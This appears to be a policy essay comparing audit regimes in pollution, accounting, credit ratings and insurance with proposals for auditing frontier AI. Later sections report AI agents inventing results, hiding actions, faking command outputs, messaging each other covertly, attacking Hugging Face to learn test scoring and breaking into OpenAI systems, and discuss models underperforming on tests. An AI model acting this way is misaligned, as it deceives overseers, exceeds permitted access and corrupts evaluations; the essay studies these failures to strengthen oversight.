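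Other studies use differences in when auditors were first inspected. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's unexpected profits or losses after inspections of its auditor began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that a foreign auditor's first inspection also improved its work for clients not listed in the United States. The PCAOB had no authority over those clients' audits, so the auditor had apparently changed its general practice.

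DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied how audit firms' reports changed after PCAOB inspectors criticised, in writing, the firms' checks on internal controls. The 2015 version of the study covers 13,933 reports by auditors on companies' internal controls for 2010 to 2013. An adverse report means that the controls have a serious weakness. The study compares each audit firm with itself over time and allows for changes that affected all firms. Moving from light to heavy criticism (the 10th to the 90th percentile) raised the predicted share of adverse reports from 2.0% to 5.2%.

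DeFond and Lennox give several reasons to doubt that firms issued more adverse reports just to please the inspectors. Criticism of other parts of a firm's audits had no clear effect on these reports. The extra adverse reports went at least as much to companies that later had to correct their accounts as to other companies, which suggests the reports were deserved. Audit fees also rose at the larger firms, as expected if auditors were doing more work. However, the PCAOB does not choose audits at random, and a firm with a bad inspection may have been about to improve anyway.

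Inspections work less well if auditors know which audits someone will check. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examines the checks that audit firms carry out on their own teams. The checks were often predictable, and teams concentrated their effort on the audits that inspectors would choose. After a good rating, the teams went back to their earlier level of effort. The back-checks in Gujarat avoided this problem because they were unpredictable.

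### Credit ratings and the 2008 crisis

A company or bank that wants to sell a bond usually asks an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P) to grade the risk that it will not repay. In the issuer-pays system, the seller pays for the rating and investors can see it for free. This avoids a problem with charging investors, who can easily pass a rating on to people who haven't paid, but it also means that the agency's customer wants a high grade.

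Before 2008, much of the rating agencies' growth came from mortgage securities. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the payments in slices. Holders of the top slice were paid first, so they lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted. This let banks turn risky mortgages into bonds rated AAA, the highest grade.

Suppose a pool contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of a loss is less than one in 10 million. But suppose there is a one in 20 chance that house prices fall across the country and 30% of borrowers default. Each mortgage can still have a 5% risk overall, but the top slice now loses money about one time in 20. The grade depends almost entirely on how defaults are assumed to be linked, and there was little recent experience of a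 national fall in house prices to test that assumption.

A credit rating agency that made a more cautious assumption would have lost business to its rivals. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007. Agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the securities that received that grade in 2006. Banks and pension funds had bought these securities partly because regulations treated them as very safe, so the downgrades spread losses and forced sales through the financial system. S&P later paid almost $1.4 billion to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million.

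The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays system. It found that even among mortgage securities, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. The ratings therefore ranked the securities correctly, but a bank also needed to know how much money it might lose on an AAA bond.

### When S&P changed who paid

In 1970, Moody's switched from charging investors for corporate bond ratings to charging the bonds' sellers, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four years between the two changes as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

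S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until July 1974, when S&P joined Moody's in charging bond sellers. The difference then disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which cut the interest on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues put the saving at $51,000 a year, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a general change in the economy can't easily explain the result. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was larger, such as those likely to bring in higher fees, which makes it less plausible that S&P made a general change to its methods in 1974 for some other reason. It is harder to tell whether the new ratings were worse. S&P could have been too strict before 1974, and agreement with Moody's doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since Moody's was already charging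 sellers.

Mählmann's *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (2011) comes closer to measuring accuracy. Companies that had been with an agency for longer had better ratings than similar companies, but they did not default less often. Investors seemed to notice, and paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. Competition between agencies may not help either, since Becker and Milbourn (2011), whom Bennett and colleagues cite, found that ratings went up after a third agency entered the market.

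Going back to charging investors would not necessarily solve the problem. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Some investors want high returns but have to hold extra capital against low-rated bonds, so they benefit from generous ratings, as the seller does.

### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

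The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set up an office in the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine each rating agency every year, made it easier for investors to sue the agencies, and told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, but it kept the issuer-pays system. Congress also had the SEC study a plan for a public board to assign agencies to mortgage securities, much like random assignment in Gujarat, but the SEC never adopted the plan.

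One provision of the Act failed almost at once. It exposed rating agencies to the same liability as other experts if a bond's official sales documents quoted their ratings, so the agencies refused to let companies quote them. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for some asset-backed bonds, and companies couldn't sell these bonds without them. The SEC's staff waived the requirement within days.

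*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act. Ratings became lower, but not more accurate. Agencies gave more low ratings to companies that did not go on to default, and investors reacted less to downgrades. Agencies seem to have protected themselves by giving more pessimistic ratings, much as some auditors do by warning that a client might fail. The Act applied to all the agencies at once, just after a financial crisis, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the crisis. The study also leaves out mortgage securities, where the worst failures had been.

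### Comparing these results with the experiments

The statistical studies mostly find effects in the same direction as the experiments. Auditors and rating agencies are more lenient towards whoever pays them or could take business elsewhere, as the Gujarat auditors and the Big Four accountants were. Checking auditors' work also appears to improve it, as back-checks probably did in Gujarat.

The new system in Gujarat removed about 80% of the gap between auditors' reports and the back-checks, while labour auditors recorded only 8% fewer violations when the supplier paid. But the Gujarat system changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and who checked the work. Short and colleagues estimated only the effect of who paid, and a brand still read the reports. Changing only who pays will probably have a much smaller effect than the Gujarat system did.

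The evidence also conflicts on whether payment matters at all. Moore and colleagues varied how they paid advisers in a laboratory and found no significant difference in the advisers' private estimates. S&P's ratings, by contrast, rose most where fees were likely to be higher. The laboratory groups were small and the stakes were a few dollars, so the evidence from real fees deserves more weight here. The evidence on Egan-Jones, however, fits the laboratory finding that people lean towards whichever side they work for.

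### Why recorded violations are a poor measure of real ones

The number of violations in an audit report depends on three things:

recorded violations = real violations × share the auditor finds × share of those the auditor reports

Suppose a factory has 10 violations and its auditor finds and reports 8 of them. A second factory has 40 violations, and its auditor finds 20 but reports only 8. Both factories will have 8 violations on record. If the second factory then gets a better auditor, its record will look much worse even if its actual violations haven't changed.

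The PCAOB's figures are hard to interpret because the deficiency rate can rise while auditors get better at their work. In 2010 its inspectors began to look harder at how auditors checked internal controls. The share of inspected Big Four audits with deficiencies in those checks rose from 4% in 2010 to 33% in 2013, according to DeFond and Lennox. Yet auditors became better at spotting bad controls during the same years. Among Big Four clients that later had to correct their accounts, the share that had received an adverse report on their controls rose from 3.8% to 9.0%.

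The recent fall in Big Four deficiencies, from 20% to 8% in a year, is ambiguous for the same reason. In September 2025, the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, credited the firms' own efforts, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Preliminary results had already improved by then, months before the new chairman took office, so the new board's intervention can't explain the whole fall. However, in July 2026 a large law firm was telling audit firms that there had never been a better time to challenge inspection findings, as the former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer reported on CLS Blue Sky Blog. Successful challenges would reduce reported deficiencies without improving audits.

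The Center for Audit Quality, the industry's own body, plays down the findings. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. An auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be right, but companies correct only the errors that somebody finds, so this figure has a similar weakness.

A count also gives serious and trivial violations equal weight. In the labour audits, a locked fire exit and an inadequate first-aid kit each added one to the total. The worst 1% of cars produce about 20% of all car emissions, so a test station that wrongly passes a few of them does far more harm than its pass rate suggests.

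Auditors rarely record some kinds of violation. ISEAL's *'Good intentions are not enough'* reports that only 935 of the 235,000 violations auditors recorded over three years in one large database of factory audits concerned problems specific to women. The low count is more likely due to what auditors look for, and what workers will tell a stranger, than to an absence of such problems.

Researchers can avoid much of this by using a measure that the auditor does not produce, such as bond defaults or a second pollution reading at the same chimney. In Gujarat, auditors in the new system reported more violations while the plants were becoming cleaner, so anyone who had only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform made pollution worse.

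## Comparisons across industries and how far they apply to AI

Frontier AI companies have no long record of audits, so people who design audits for them draw lessons from other industries. Those lessons apply only if AI resembles those industries in the ways that affect auditing. Three groups of researchers have made the comparison in detail. They agree that companies should not be left to check themselves, but disagree about how much of the checking the state should do.

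### Nine industries

Stein and colleagues examined eight American auditing regimes and one from the EU. They recorded who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it, and rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors. Four of the factors make up what they call criticality, and each has a rough measure:

- harm to outsiders, from the British government's register of national risks
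- uncertainty about the risks, from the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft
- the difficulty of verifying a company's claims, from how invasive the tests are
- the sensitivity of the information, from government rules on who may see it.

The other three factors are market concentration, the rarity of auditors' skills (measured by salaries) and public interest (measured by Google News results). Concentration is measured by the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of the market. AI scores 1,875 (2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5²), on the assumption that two developers have 25% of the market each and four have 12.5% each. Nuclear power scores 1,500.

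The table shows each industry's average score across the seven factors (low = 1, high = 3) and its rank by the share of auditing that public bodies do.

| What auditors check | Average rating | Rank by public involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 1 |
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | 2 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | 3 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | 5 |
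| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | 6 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | 7 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | 8 |
| Credit ratings | 1.50 | 9 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies do more where criticality and market concentration are high. The pattern is very regular, but they chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high partly by looking at these nine cases, and they admit that the categories are somewhat arbitrary. Medical software's "high" rating for harm to outsiders also looks like a mistake, because online platforms are rated "low" with the same entry (a limited impact with a likelihood of 1% to 5%). Correcting it would lower medical software's score to 2.00, the same as platforms, and would not change the general pattern.

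The low score for credit ratings is a bigger problem. Stein and colleagues estimated the harm to outsiders using the register's entry for a technical failure at a large retail bank. This method places credit ratings among the industries with the least need for state involvement, even though inflated ratings helped cause the 2008 financial crisis and were one of the costliest audit failures on record. The study does not measure whether audits work, and the failure of credit ratings is a good reason not to assume that the bodies now doing the auditing are the right ones.

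For AI, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave a range of 1.70 to 2.86, from just below power grids to above nuclear plants. Where AI belongs in that range depends mostly on how much harm it could do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that AI companies and legislators in several American states now recognise the possibility of catastrophic harm, for instance from biological weapons, though experts still disagree about the danger.

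The number of auditors a government would need is just as uncertain. Stein and colleagues scaled other regulators' staff numbers to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, which they estimated at $25 billion a year. The result is 600 to 900 people if AI resembles aviation, but fewer than 30 if it resembles credit ratings.

### The three-step logic in two audits

Stein and colleagues draw three questions for a government from this pattern. How critical is the audit? Who has the staff, skills and access to do it, or could build them efficiently? Given those answers, which kind of auditor has the necessary qualities?

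An audit of written governance procedures might check whether an AI company follows its rule that a committee must review the safety tests before each release. The auditor would read the minutes, ask staff what happened and look for exceptions. Stein and colleagues consider such audits fairly standard, and think they rarely involve information that would harm the public if it leaked, so criticality is low. Many firms already employ people who do similar compliance work elsewhere. The staffing estimates that Stein and colleagues collected from 11 specialists add up to roughly one to nine person-months. A private firm is therefore the suitable auditor, with a public body to accredit it and punish poor work.

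Now suppose an audit tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The testers train a copy of the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and study its internal workings for signs of abilities that its answers don't show. The audit is critical because the possible harm is extreme, there is no settled procedure, and the results could help an attacker. Few companies build such models, so a public body could audit all of them, but it would need biologists and machine-learning engineers. Such a test would take about 15 to 125 person-months by the same specialists' estimates. Stein and colleagues would assign the audit to a public body or experts it appoints, perhaps in a team with senior people from the company.

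The answer is less convincing for governance audits. Whether a committee really weighed the evidence is a matter of judgement, so auditors can favour a client without noticing. These audits can be critical, because the decision to release a dangerous model can matter as much as any test of it. Brundage and colleagues warn of pressure on safety teams to approve releases early to meet deadlines, and an auditor who wants repeat business might not ask about it.

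### Outside auditors and the state

Raji and colleagues compared a wider range of American audit schemes, including checks on organic food and children's toys. All the schemes gave auditors access to confidential information. When the auditee chose and paid a third-party auditor, the auditor needed accreditation. Raji and colleagues warn that if a company picks the auditor, pays for the audit, sets its scope and can ignore the result, the audit may be no better than a self-assessment.

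They want a regulator or an accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay for the audit. An oversight board would discipline auditors, and a register would hold at least a summary of every audit, so that a company could not hide a bad one. They would also let journalists, law firms and campaign groups qualify as auditors. They prefer accreditation to strict state licensing, because studies of accountants and dentists found that stricter licensing did little to improve quality, and it tends to reduce the number of people in a profession.

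This openness suits audits for discrimination, which outsiders can sometimes do by sending matched applications to a hiring system. It suits frontier AI less well, because the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues propose involve material that no company would show to journalists.

Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors under public oversight. In their view, governments have trouble hiring enough specialists and keeping up with new models, but unsupervised private auditors would gradually come to treat audits as a formality. They propose that a body like the PCAOB set standards, inspect the auditors and have the power to remove their accreditation. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much it could have missed.

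| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; tests from outside the model, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Deliberate concealment; systems the company does not mention | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months; some access to internals, samples of records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
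| 3 | Years; full access to models, staff and decisions | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; also tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet | Several million dollars a year |

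Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are guesses. They recommend level one for all frontier AI, and level two soon for the most advanced developers. They expected level two to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought the higher levels might follow in 2027 if investment began quickly. Level four borrows from arms control, and they envision using it, for example, to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

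Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend a payment model. They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and payments from business customers, and think there is too little evidence to choose among them. Their caution is defensible, since even the rating agency that investors paid leaned towards its customers. But the evidence against letting the auditee pay is much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement, and while the question stays open, the auditee pays by default. They partly accept this, because at level three they would require someone other than the auditee to pay.

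Stein and colleagues divide the work into separate audits and give the most sensitive ones to officials. Brundage and colleagues disagree with this role for the state, mainly because they want one lead auditor to understand the whole company. A company can have one sound model and another that is badly protected, and splitting the work makes such gaps easier to miss. Brundage and colleagues also worry about giving any single institution, including a government, too much power over AI.

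The third cause is a different estimate of what governments can do, and Brundage and colleagues' own figures weaken their case on this point. They report that Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. METR, a leading private evaluator, had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The American government's equivalent had far fewer resources than the British one, so the gap between the two governments may mostly reflect political will. It is also relevant that several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that could do the audits.

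The two proposals differ less than they first appear to. Brundage and colleagues think level four would probably need government involvement, and Stein and colleagues would leave most governance and security audits to private firms. They disagree mainly about who should now test models for the most dangerous abilities. Stein and colleagues have the better case on that question, at least in a country whose government is willing to hire the people needed to do the testing.

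### No settled standard

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found no criteria for auditing frontier AI that were both widely accepted and detailed enough. Regulations generally required companies to have safety policies but let them decide most of the content.

Engineers took about four years to write the common American boiler code, but boilers had been exploding for decades by then, so the engineers had a good idea of what went wrong. Company reports on climate change are probably a closer match for AI. Raji and colleagues cite a study of what companies disclosed after the American securities regulator issued guidance. Some disclosed nothing, some used boilerplate and some gave detailed figures. An auditor could confirm that each report was accurate without learning which company had the bigger problem. The study recommended separate standards for each industry.

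Inspectors can disagree about how to apply even a detailed standard. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more consistent. AI auditors could measure disagreement from the start by having two teams judge the same evidence separately, and Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing how often auditors agree. If auditors rarely agree, a company's result depends heavily on which one it gets, so companies have a strong incentive to shop for a favourable auditor.

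### Systems that change within weeks

If a company changes its system every three weeks, an audit that takes three months will be out of date when it appears. Brundage and colleagues give examples of changes other than a new model, such as connecting the model to a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. They found that companies often made changes without giving outside assessors early access, and that most assessments examined a system at a single point in time.

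Aviation regulators have long dealt with changing products by reviewing each change to a certified design. This works only if somebody recognises an important change and reports it, which Boeing failed to do with the flight-control software on the 737 MAX.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would look closely at a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and examine training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would monitor the public product continuously. A certificate would state the version and settings it covers and lapse after a material change.

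An accountant judging what is material can start from 5% of profit, but there is no similar figure for a change in an AI model's behaviour. Until there is one, it would be sensible to audit how the company decides which changes need new tests. That procedure changes much more slowly than the models do, and the 737 MAX process failed at the equivalent step.

### Models that can recognise a test

Organizations often behave better when they know inspectors are coming. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the wards as cleaner during inspection periods. The usual remedy is to inspect without notice.

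Volkswagen's cheating was harder to catch because software in its diesel cars detected the standard laboratory test and turned up the pollution controls. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where some emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in 2015, and the EU added road tests for new models in 2017.

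An AI model might behave differently in a test without anyone at the company intending it. Brundage and colleagues expect deliberate underperformance to become more likely as systems become more capable. They want auditors to keep their test questions secret and run them where the company cannot watch. Auditors could also plant distinctive text in the questions so that they could later check whether the company had trained a model on them. These measures help when a company coaches its model, but less so when the model can tell a test from real use. In that case, auditors would need to study the model's internal workings.

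Punishing Volkswagen gives other carmakers a reason not to write software that cheats emissions tests. Punishment is less useful against behaviour that an AI developer does not know about, though the developer then has its own reasons to help the auditor find it. The road test is also hard to copy for AI. Auditors can watch how a model handles ordinary requests from real users, but very few of those users will be trying to make a biological weapon, and nobody should let one succeed to make the test realistic.

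### Few developers and few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety tests of frontier AI. The EU faced a similar shortage of notified bodies, and gave manufacturers of older medical devices extra years to comply with its stricter rules. The delay was tolerable because many of those devices had a track record. A similar delay in AI would exempt the newest models, which people understand least.

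The small number of developers makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Rules for accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were six AI developers paying equal fees would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors who also work for other kinds of company. Many experts also own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members keep their shares if they disclose them.

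AI developers could inspect one another, as nuclear companies do through INPO. OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed the safety of each other's systems. Trout argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, which gives each developer some reason to want the others checked. But AI developers compete much more directly than the regional electricity companies that founded INPO, so they would be much more tempted to use an inspection to learn a rival's methods or delay its product.

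The small size of the frontier AI industry is an advantage for a public auditor, because six companies are far easier to cover than the thousands that sell radio devices in the United States.

### Secrets that bear on national security

A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Each auditor with deep access is another person a spy could recruit or hack. Security is therefore a legitimate reason for companies to limit access, but they can also use it as an excuse.

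Older regimes mostly handle this by controlling who the auditor is. In the United States, NRC staff inspect nuclear plant security themselves, including by staging mock attacks. For its contractors' cybersecurity, the Defense Department has accredited private firms assess many companies that hold sensitive information, while its own staff do the highest-level assessments. This is close to what Stein and colleagues propose for AI.

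Companies can also control what the auditor sees. Before a merger, rival companies often let a small "clean team" study their confidential figures, on the condition that its members take no part in decisions where the figures would give an advantage. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps the model secret from the tester and the test secret from the company, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

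These comparisons offer little help with auditing across borders. China requires companies to store some data locally, and the United States restricts the transfer of AI technology to certain countries. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release. Congress got American inspectors into Chinese audit firms by threatening to cut off Chinese companies' access to American investors, but no country has an equally simple threat to make over AI.

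### Losses too large or too rare for insurers to price

Boiler insurers inspected boilers carefully because they paid for the damage when one exploded. If insurers had a similar stake in AI, they might pay for honest audits. Brundage and colleagues think such insurers would have strong reasons to want accurate audits.

The market for AI insurance is still unsettled. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI failure and attack with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers now cover particular problems, such as a model that becomes less accurate over time or produces false information. Others are adding clauses that exclude AI. Many older policies neither explicitly cover AI risks nor exclude them, so a customer may have cover that the insurer never priced, and an insurer that has not noticed a risk will not ask for an audit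 of it. Leung and colleagues counted a risk as covered if an insurer's public description named it, so they treat their figures as an upper limit on coverage.

Cyberattacks caused the same confusion over what insurance covered. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the Lloyd's insurance market told its members to state explicitly whether their policies covered cyber losses. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies, and to require frontier AI companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI.

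Clear wording would not solve the problem of shared models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect claims of $10 million a year, and $20 million will be enough in more than 99.8% of years. If the businesses all use the same model and a fault in it would hit them all at once, the expected claims are still $10 million a year, but once in a hundred years the insurer owes $1 billion. Leung and colleagues consider this the only really new problem that AI poses for insurers. Treating such failures as independent would resemble the mistake made about mortgage defaults before 2008, though insurers can at least ask which model each customer uses.

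A catastrophe caused by a single developer is even harder to insure. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. The economy is therefore largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

Insurance also makes policyholders less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. Trout argues that insurance makes the world safer only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions outweigh this effect. Critics have found cases where insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Trout nevertheless thinks insurance has the most potential for catastrophic risks. A company's customers already punish it for ordinary product failures, but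 they do much less to discourage a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

Brundage and colleagues nearly take the opposite view. They expect insurance to be most useful for the everyday risks of using AI, and less useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. (Trout is one of their many co-authors, not all of whom endorse everything in the paper.) They are probably right about what will happen if governments do nothing. Trout agrees that the market will not cover catastrophes by itself, and would have the law require such cover. One specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would cover a few major companies for catastrophes only. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it owned alone.

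American reactor owners already share the cost of large accidents in a similar way. Terrorism insurance instead relies on government support. Insurers began to exclude terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2002 Congress required them to offer coverage and promised to share the largest losses. This made coverage available again, but an insurer has less reason to inspect closely if the government will pay for much of the damage.

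Even Trout's version would give developers only a small part of the incentive they should have. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster and has $20 billion of insurance. A safety measure that halves the chance is worth $5 billion a year to society. It reduces the insurer's expected claims by only $100 million a year, so even a premium discount equal to that full amount would reflect only 2% of the benefit. The insurer might pay a few million dollars for a level-three audit, but it would have no financial reason to insist on a precaution that cost the developer $1 billion a year.

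## What the first audits of AI companies have shown

Two laws already required outside audits of algorithms when a frontier AI developer first let outsiders work in its offices. One covers hiring software in New York City, and the other the largest online platforms in the EU. Under both, the auditee chooses and pays its auditor.

### Hiring software in New York

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires employers that use software to score or screen job applicants to have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and racial group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so software can't fail the audit.

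For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for documents required by Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring software. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only software that replaces or heavily influences human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such software or is ignoring the law. An employer whose audit went badly also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

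The city's consumer protection department was supposed to deal with this. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In a back-check like those in Gujarat, but of the regulator, the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

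### Large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year an outside firm must judge whether the platform has met its duties, such as explaining why it removed a post and reducing risks to elections and children. The independence rules are stricter than New York's, because an auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row. The Big Four accounting firms did most of the first audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a small AI company, audited Wikipedia.

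Most conclusions about individual duties were favourable. But a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, and several platforms received negative opinions. A listed company would dread such an opinion on its accounts, whereas a platform that receives one has a month to set out what it will change or explain why it won't.

In 2021, before the Act passed, the legal scholars Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned that auditors would be easy to capture if they depended on a few very large platforms for work. After the first reports, critics were at least as worried about the standards as about capture. The Act requires platforms to reduce "systemic risks" but doesn't specify by how much, so auditors had to choose benchmarks, often starting from the platform's own. Understandably, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating,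 but these were often the duties the public cared about most.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders first examined frontier AI by testing the models. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Outsiders began reviewing companies' own reasoning about risk more recently. Anthropic argues in published reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the nonprofit METR has published reviews of those reports since October 2025.

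METR sees more than the public does. For a review in March 2026, it read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

The most critical review came out in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and had cited a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small and its answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

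On this evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed in the end because its own tests had since found that the model could not do such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. It is fair to use this later evidence to judge a risk report, but some of it existed only because the model had been on sale for months, so it couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to release the model.

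METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it reviewed both the original and the expected revision and told readers to rely on the first review. This is more open than financial auditing, where a company normally corrects its accounts before anyone outside sees them.

METR also ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report documents 44 incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) acted against their users' intentions, for instance by inventing results or hiding what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

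### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

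These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total.

The extra days let the team correct a mistake that it would have missed in a two-day investigation. At first the team had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, some of which the team already had. Until that visit, the team thought "PHASEONE", a word in many of the messages, was a stage of the agents' project, but it was usually the name of one agent, which had organised a lot of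 the work.

Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of words or word fragments, so the team used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to read much of the material. The team did not catch Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Gullibility was the more obvious problem. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

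The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, an agent had faked the recorded output of a command, apparently as a small experiment. An accountant who suspects a forged invoice can call the supplier, but this team had to work with partly forged records and an assistant built by the company it was auditing.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. The team could not examine the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told reporters that this later break-in was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. The team also could not run the main model in the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its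 own researchers from using the model too.

Even so, the investigation produced the most detailed public account of the incident, and OpenAI deserves some credit for letting the team come back. California's attorney general has since sued the company and called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outsiders have investigated very few of those incidents as thoroughly.

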